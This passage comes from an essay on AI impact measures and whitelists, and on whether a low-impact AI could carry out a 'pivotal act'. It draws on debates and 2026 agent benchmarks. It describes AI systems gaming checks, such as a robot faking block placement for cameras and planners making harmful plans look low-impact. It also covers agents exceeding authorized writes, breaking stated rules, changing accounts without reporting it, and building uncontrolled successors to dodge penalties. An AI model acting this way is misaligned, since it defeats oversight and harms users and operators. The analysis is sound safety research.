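| Does this and destroys one other state | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can still be undone by the AI | 0 | 0 |
| Closes off the four for good and opens three | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Can still be undone, but opens three | 0 | 0.3 |

Preventing the hostile AGI carries a penalty of 0.4 before weighting by μ, four times the penalty for destroying one of the other states. If success is worth 1, the AI will perform the act only if μ is below 2.5. The weighted penalty for destroying another state is then less than 0.25, so the AI will do it whenever that adds at least 0.25 to its expected task score. A larger rescue makes this worse. If eight of the ten states were hostile, μ would have to be below 1.25, and the weighted penalty for destroying each of the two remaining states would be less than 0.125.

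The penalty disappears if the AI could still undo the act, for example by shutting down the uploaded researchers and building a hostile AGI itself. Relative reachability depends on whether the AI could reach a state, not on how likely that state is. If reachability is discounted by 1% per step and the hostile states were originally close at hand, needing ten extra steps to get back to them would raise the penalty only to about 0.04. AUP is almost as lenient toward easily reversible actions.

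This leaves room for a pivotal act, but it gives the AI a reason to keep the catastrophe reachable. It also lets the AI do other harm with little penalty. Naiff and Goel observe that a sufficiently powerful agent can take drastic actions while keeping all its options, so relative reachability restrains an AI less as it gains power. For example, an AI that seized a country would incur only a small penalty if it could always give the country back.

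AUP is meant to prevent this by penalizing the new power, which is why the penalties in the last two rows are higher under AUP. Yet a pivotal act may require new power, such as control of molecular machinery. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains can hinder desirable change more than penalizing losses does.

Counting gains as impact can give the rescue the maximum penalty. Suppose a hostile AGI will take over unless the AI acts, and the comparison extends far enough ahead to include the takeover. The AI can then reach only the four hostile states if it does nothing, and only the other six if it acts. The relative reachability penalty is still 0.4, but the AUP penalty rises to 1, its maximum here, because it counts the six states gained as well as the four lost.

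The formula does not distinguish a hostile AGI that would disable the AI from an operator with an off-switch. A commenter on *Towards a new impact measure* noticed the same ambiguity in one of Turner's grid worlds, where the button could be a supervisor's signal that the agent should leave alone or an obstacle that it should remove. The agent needs more information to tell which it is.

Both measures also track the AI's options when they should track people's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the futures that AUP protects as "the agent's own options". People could lose nearly everything without any change in what the AI can do. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, first analyzed by Armstrong, in which an AI avoids a penalty on gaining power by building a separate agent that it doesn't control.

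Uploading fifty researchers is a similar case. The AI creates fast, capable minds outside its control, and AUP penalizes their later achievements only if these change the AI's own ability to achieve goals. AUP might therefore allow the upload, but for the same reason it might also allow the AI to create a hostile successor.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people care about them, and learning the weights from human feedback. Giving the four hostile states a weight of zero would remove the penalty for the rescue and keep the penalty for making any of the other states unreachable. But somebody would have to tell the AI which futures are bad.

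### Shah's objection and Turner's reply

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, raised a general version of this difficulty in comments on Turner's work. He doubted that an impact measure could be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (loose enough to let the AI do useful work) all at once. For example, a penalty of 1.01 on everything except inaction met nearly all of Turner's published criteria, but an agent whose reward was at most 1 would never do anything under it.

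Turner replied that nobody had yet described a terrible catastrophe with a low objective impact, or a goal that AUP could not pursue in a low-impact way. AUP made a goal impossible only if it ruled out every method of achieving it. This is a reasonable answer for painting cars, which people can do with ordinary paint. It's much weaker for a pivotal act, because every method is meant to cause a large change. The methods most likely to pass are those whose effects AUP doesn't measure, and catastrophes can pass that way too.

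In Turner's 2018 version, the AI would estimate the impact of making one paperclip at each step, and the operators would set its allowance as a multiple of that estimate. This gives people an intuitive place to start. But an allowance large enough for a pivotal act would also permit any other action with the same impact or less.

In the same exchange with Shah, another commenter questioned whether failure would involve more impact than success. People want AI to help enforce agreements, improve institutions and manage dangerous technology, which are also large changes. The commenter expected failure to come more from gradual loss of control than from one conspicuous act.

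Turner answered that low-impact agents could at least slow events down, and might allow people to build technical oracles that help solve alignment, but acknowledged that using the oracles would not, on a simple reading, be low-impact. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner later listed the possibility that useful work would be far harder for low-impact agents, and said it was unclear how impact measures would help produce a good and stable future.

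### Changing how the penalty and the task combine

More recent designs keep parts of AUP but change how it interacts with the task. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller AI models. They penalize the total difference between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a cautious default. This could bring in human judgment, but an overseer that rated a pivotal act far above the default would add as much to the penalty as one that rated it equally far below.

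*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes another option, a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first and then reduces side effects as far as a small allowed loss of performance permits. An AI built this way would go ahead with the upload, but it would choose the plan with the lowest penalty among those that got the researchers running. In the ten-state illustration, it would prefer a plan that closed off two hostile states to one that closed off all four.

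Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does the opposite. Corrigible agents accept correction and shutdown. Nayebi's agent adds up five scores, with weights that decrease in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The impact score, U₄, is zero or negative and uses a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs. If α₄ and α₅ are the weights on impact and the task, Nayebi requires:

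α₄ > (2B/c) α₅

The task score lies between −B and B, and the guarantee holds if c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. The agent can then gain at most 2Bα₅ from the task, which is less than the weighted penalty for the smallest measurable impact. With B = 1 and c = 0.01, α₄ is more than 200 times α₅. A pivotal act with an impact of 0.4 would incur a weighted penalty of more than 80α₅ and gain at most 2α₅, so no task score in the permitted range could offset the penalty.

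*Towards a new impact measure* argues that, if every computable goal counts as an auxiliary goal, any action that changes the agent's prospects on its own task also changes its prospects on at least one other goal. The agent could therefore do useful work while leaving all its auxiliary goals unaffected only if its designers left out the goals that the task affects. For a pivotal act, they would have to decide in advance which enormous changes not to count.

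Human approval doesn't solve this. In the multi-step version, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. The formal definition of failure includes any round in which U₄ is below zero, even if a person approved the action, although one passage in Nayebi's proofs describes the aim as preventing irreversible actions "that the human does not explicitly approve". An approved upload that changed the auxiliary scores would therefore count as a failure. The agent can foresee this and would score higher by requesting permission for something harmless, so the operators might never get the chance to approve the upload.

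Designers could add an exception that sets U₄ to zero whenever a person has approved the action. This would allow the upload, but it would also allow every side effect of the approved plan, including any the person didn't notice.

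## Can people list the effects a pivotal act is allowed to have?

Operators could approve individual effects instead of a whole plan. Yudkowsky suggested this as a fallback in case no rule can separate allowed consequences from side effects without referring to human values. The operators would write a whitelist, a short list of consequences they want or don't mind, and the AI would minimize every other change. For a cancer cure, the list might include people noticing that they feel healthier and a larger population using more resources.

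### Writing the list

In the distance measure from Yudkowsky's Stanford talk, a whitelist W removes some variables from the sum:

R = Σ ‖xᵢᵃ − xᵢ^∅‖, over every i not in W

The entries have to be precise. If the operators exempt the number of deaths per year, the AI has no reason to kill people to offset the cure, but this part of the penalty no longer covers deaths that the cure itself causes. A narrower entry, such as "fewer people die of cancer", fixes that, but the survivors will draw pensions and need housing. Unless the operators exempt those changes too, the AI has a reason to prevent them. Each new entry has further consequences, and exempting all such consequences at once is the patch that allowed the self-replicating pink paint.

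Nobody can list in advance the consequences of uploading fifty researchers, because they depend on what the researchers discover. The only practical entry on the list of allowed effects is something like "whatever the researchers decide to do". That covers the rescued galaxies, but it also covers any harm the AI causes through the researchers. If the scanner slightly distorted their judgment, everything they did as a result would be exempt from the impact penalty.

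Yudkowsky also worried that the AI would try to influence the list. If operators can add entries while the AI is running, an entry that exempts a change of size d raises the AI's score by μd, so the AI gains by persuading them to add it. Finalizing the list before the AI runs removes that incentive, but the AI can still search for plans whose worst effects fall under an existing entry, including a carelessly written one. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would neither try to influence the list nor search for such plans, but did not say how to build one.

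### Reporting what is not on the list

In the other half of the fallback, the AI uses the impact measure to report the remaining large effects of its plan in order of size, and the operators decide which ones to question. In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) says such a measure must catch every change that people might care about, without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact.

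It is hard for an AI to report every effect people care about and still keep the report short enough to read. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI offers to free up computer storage and plans to do it by overwriting everyone's music. If the AI doesn't know that people value music, it may not mention the overwriting. If it reports every changed file, nobody will finish reading the report.

Sorting a pivotal act's effects by size doesn't help much, because the rescued galaxies would be at the top of the report and a small radioactive leak near the bottom.

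### Can the AI learn what belongs on the list?

In the comments on Arbital's page about low impact, Paul Christiano called a hand-written list of forbidden changes a "straw alternative". He proposed an AI that avoids any change it predicts a person would call problematic if asked. An AI that predicts badly would be unsure about many changes and could therefore behave cautiously.

Christiano then argued that this AI should do at least as well as one with a built-in impact measure. Suppose it can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and 1% of big changes are important. It can give every big change a 1% chance of being important. A reasonable learner will predict at least that well, and people can use its predictions to avoid or flag big changes. He added that learning had a better track record than working things out by hand and was easier to fit into existing systems.

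Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't assuming an explicit list either. He expected the training to fail, for two reasons.

His first reason was that people can check only so much. He imagined ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones per day without getting sloppy. If the AI is allowed to do anything at all, a catastrophic effect that it notices but ranks 1,000th on the list of things to check will get past the checkers. Christiano's 1% rule doesn't solve this, because it gives the catastrophe the same rank as every other big change.

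This objection is stronger for everyday work than for a single act. Operators preparing one pivotal act could spend months on the list, unless they feared that someone else would build a hostile AI first. The ten checkers can do 400 quick checks a day, so they would reach the 1,000th item on the third day. A quick check might not be enough to recognize the catastrophe, but at 40 detailed checks a day they would still reach that item on day 25. A list of a million entries would take too long at either rate.

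His second reason was that a learned concept may fail once the AI has new options. He compared this to a neural network that misclassifies certain patterns of static, except that here a planner would be searching for plans that pass the test. A related discussion on Arbital includes a small real example from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot, then to put the block there. The robot instead held the block so that it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. Adding data about the robot's joint positions seems to have fixed the problem.

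That fix was possible because people could see where the block was. With a pivotal act, operators may not be able to tell that a plan only looks harmless. Christiano said his concern was the move from a weak agent with simple plans to a smarter agent with cleverer ones, because the smarter agent might make its plans appear low-impact.

An experiment could settle part of this dispute. Researchers would train an AI to predict people's objections to familiar plans, then test it on harmful plans that use technology missing from its training. They would record how high the AI ranked the real harms and how many false alarms it ranked above them. Christiano's view would gain support if the real harms stayed near the top as the technology became stranger and the planner more capable.

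Christiano called the disagreement an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that his main worry was whether anyone could test it before reaching a stage where failure would be fatal. A system might do well on toy problems only because the test resembled the training. He was willing to try both approaches in parallel.

After OpenAI released GPT-4, critics of MIRI argued that language models already understand human values fairly well. A current model would surely mention the music collections, which makes that example much less worrying. But besides knowledge of what people care about today, Christiano's proposal also needs predictions that stay accurate when a more capable planner searches for their mistakes.

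### Whitelists in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests a kind of whitelist on ordinary office work. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a set of authorized writes, meaning the messages the agent may send and the records it may change. Any write outside the set counts as a side effect. The only automatic exception is marking an email as read when the agent also does something else with it, such as replying.

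In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models also commented on an open support ticket about the same problem. The user had not asked for the comment, so it counts as a side effect, even though many office workers would do the same.

Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% had at least one side effect, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The rate reached 38.8% on ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description, where the agent was supposed to ask before writing anything. The 12.8% figure is somewhat misleading because ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had a side effect.

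The researchers also tried two changes to the agents' instructions on 115 of the harder tasks. One told the agent to ask before writing to an outsider or to anything the user hadn't named. The other, which is closer to Yudkowsky's reports, told it to list all its intended writes first.

| Model | Side effects: usual / ask / list | Goal met: usual / ask / list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% / 5.2% / 13.0% | 95.7% / 79.1% / 91.3% |
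| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% / 12.2% / 20.0% | 93.9% / 80.0% / 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% / 7.0% / 13.0% | 97.4% / 84.3% / 95.7% |

Asking removed between half and three quarters of the side effects but lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points. Some of that drop comes from the test itself, since no simulated user answers the agent's questions. Listing lowered task success less but also removed fewer side effects, and its effect was statistically significant only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Nobody reviewed the lists before the agents acted, so this is a weak test of reporting to operators.

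Drawing up the whitelist was also difficult. Three people judged whether 106 of the writes were authorized and reached no clear majority on 28 of them, even though the agents had only 18 kinds of action available. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a standard closer to Christiano's proposal, based on whether an action goes materially beyond what a reasonable user would think they had authorized. That standard works for a request to edit some code, but it is much less clear what a reasonable user would think they had authorized by ordering a pivotal act.

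SABENCH is therefore decent evidence that people struggle to define what an agent is permitted to do, even for small tasks, and that agents often exceed their permissions. It can't provide an error rate for a pivotal act, because it doesn't measure what happens after an action such as sending an email, and nearly all the important effects of a pivotal act would come after the AI had acted. The agents also had no impact penalty to avoid, so their mistakes are weak evidence about whether an AI would search for gaps in a whitelist.

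### Newer agents

SABENCH tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. Results for their successors vary widely with the test. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which covers business agents, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.955 and 1 for safety. But in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) found that the four best of 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, committed violations in 22 to 24% of runs. Every task included something that could lead the agent to act wrongly, such as a false message in the company's records. Neither benchmark's results are comparable with SABENCH's, so they don't show whether side effects have become rarer.

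Two other findings bear more directly on whitelists. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When pressed to finish, the agents broke rules stated by the user in 8.5% of runs. They broke the same rules in 43.6% of runs when the rules appeared only in an internal document, and in almost all of those cases they had already opened the relevant part of the document. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result for the coding agent Claude Code, whose rate of unrequested actions rose from 0% to 17.1% when experimenters removed a sentence stating what it was authorized to do.

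Explicit limits thus seem to work fairly well on current agents, which is encouraging for whitelists. But operators can state only the limits they think of, and an impact penalty was supposed to cover the rest.

Agents also can't report effects they don't know about. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), each of 13 agents changed the wrong customer's account without comment in 11 to 20 of 87 conversations. A more complete lookup tool reduced this to at most 2 conversations for 11 of the agents, but no lookup tool can list the future effects of a new technology.

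### Would another act need a shorter list?

Yudkowsky's best-known later example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he presented it as a rough guide to how powerful an act would have to be and said he didn't advocate it. One reason was that the nanomachines destroying the GPUs would have to find them in a very complicated open environment.

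The main entry on the whitelist would simply be that GPUs stop working. Unlike the upload, this act doesn't depend on what fifty people discover. But the operators would need to decide which effects to allow in every hospital, bank and laboratory in the world that relies on GPUs. They would also have to stop the AI from offsetting the act by supplying equivalent chips. Since people could manufacture more GPUs, the AI might have to keep destroying them, which hardly fits the idea of a task with bounded effort.

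The upload could happen in one building, so its immediate effects would be far easier to list. Operators could also inspect the scanner and talk to the researchers before speeding them up. The upload therefore looks like the better candidate for a whitelist, but the list would still need the broad entry that exempts whatever the researchers do.

Yudkowsky doubts that any choice of act avoids the problem. He argued in the same essay that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act" because none exists. Such an act would have to be something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, but that people can't already do without AI. It would also have to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world a year later.

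Proving a theorem would need only a very short whitelist, because a computer can check the output, but proving a theorem isn't a pivotal act. An AI that could stop everyone else from building dangerous AGI would need abilities that make its plans hard to check. This argument strongly challenges the hope for a short whitelist, but it isn't a proof, because it rests largely on the failure to find an example and assumes that a single act has to be enough.

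### Many small acts and other developers

Critch rejects that assumption. He proposes a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions change humanity's course through separate acts. He accepts that involving more actors makes coordination harder, but thinks the process may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* mentions Christiano as another critic of MIRI's pivotal-act strategy.

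A process suits low-impact AI much better than a single act does. One AI might look for errors in a safety proposal while another helps inspectors track shipments of chips, and governments would decide what to do with the results. Each job could have a short whitelist. As with Alice and Bob, the combined effect could be large even if each AI contributed little, but here people would know about the combination and choose it. They would still have to judge whether the total effect was good, because each whitelist would cover only the effects of one job.

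The process also has to finish in time. A commenter on *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* expected that people wouldn't feel able to step back and think for long, because they wouldn't trust everyone else to give them time. Turner raises the related problem that a low-impact agent doesn't stop somebody else from building an AI without the penalty.

Competition makes this more likely, because a developer can gain an advantage by removing a penalty or a rule about asking first if it makes an AI less useful. In the SABENCH experiment, that advantage would have been 13 to 17 points of task success. For a pivotal act, removing the restriction could determine whether the AI acts or refuses. Careful developers could keep their own AIs harmless and still lose everything to a less careful developer.

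Preventing this would take an agreement that covers all developers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Governments would have to enforce the halt without waiting for a Task AGI to perform a pivotal act.
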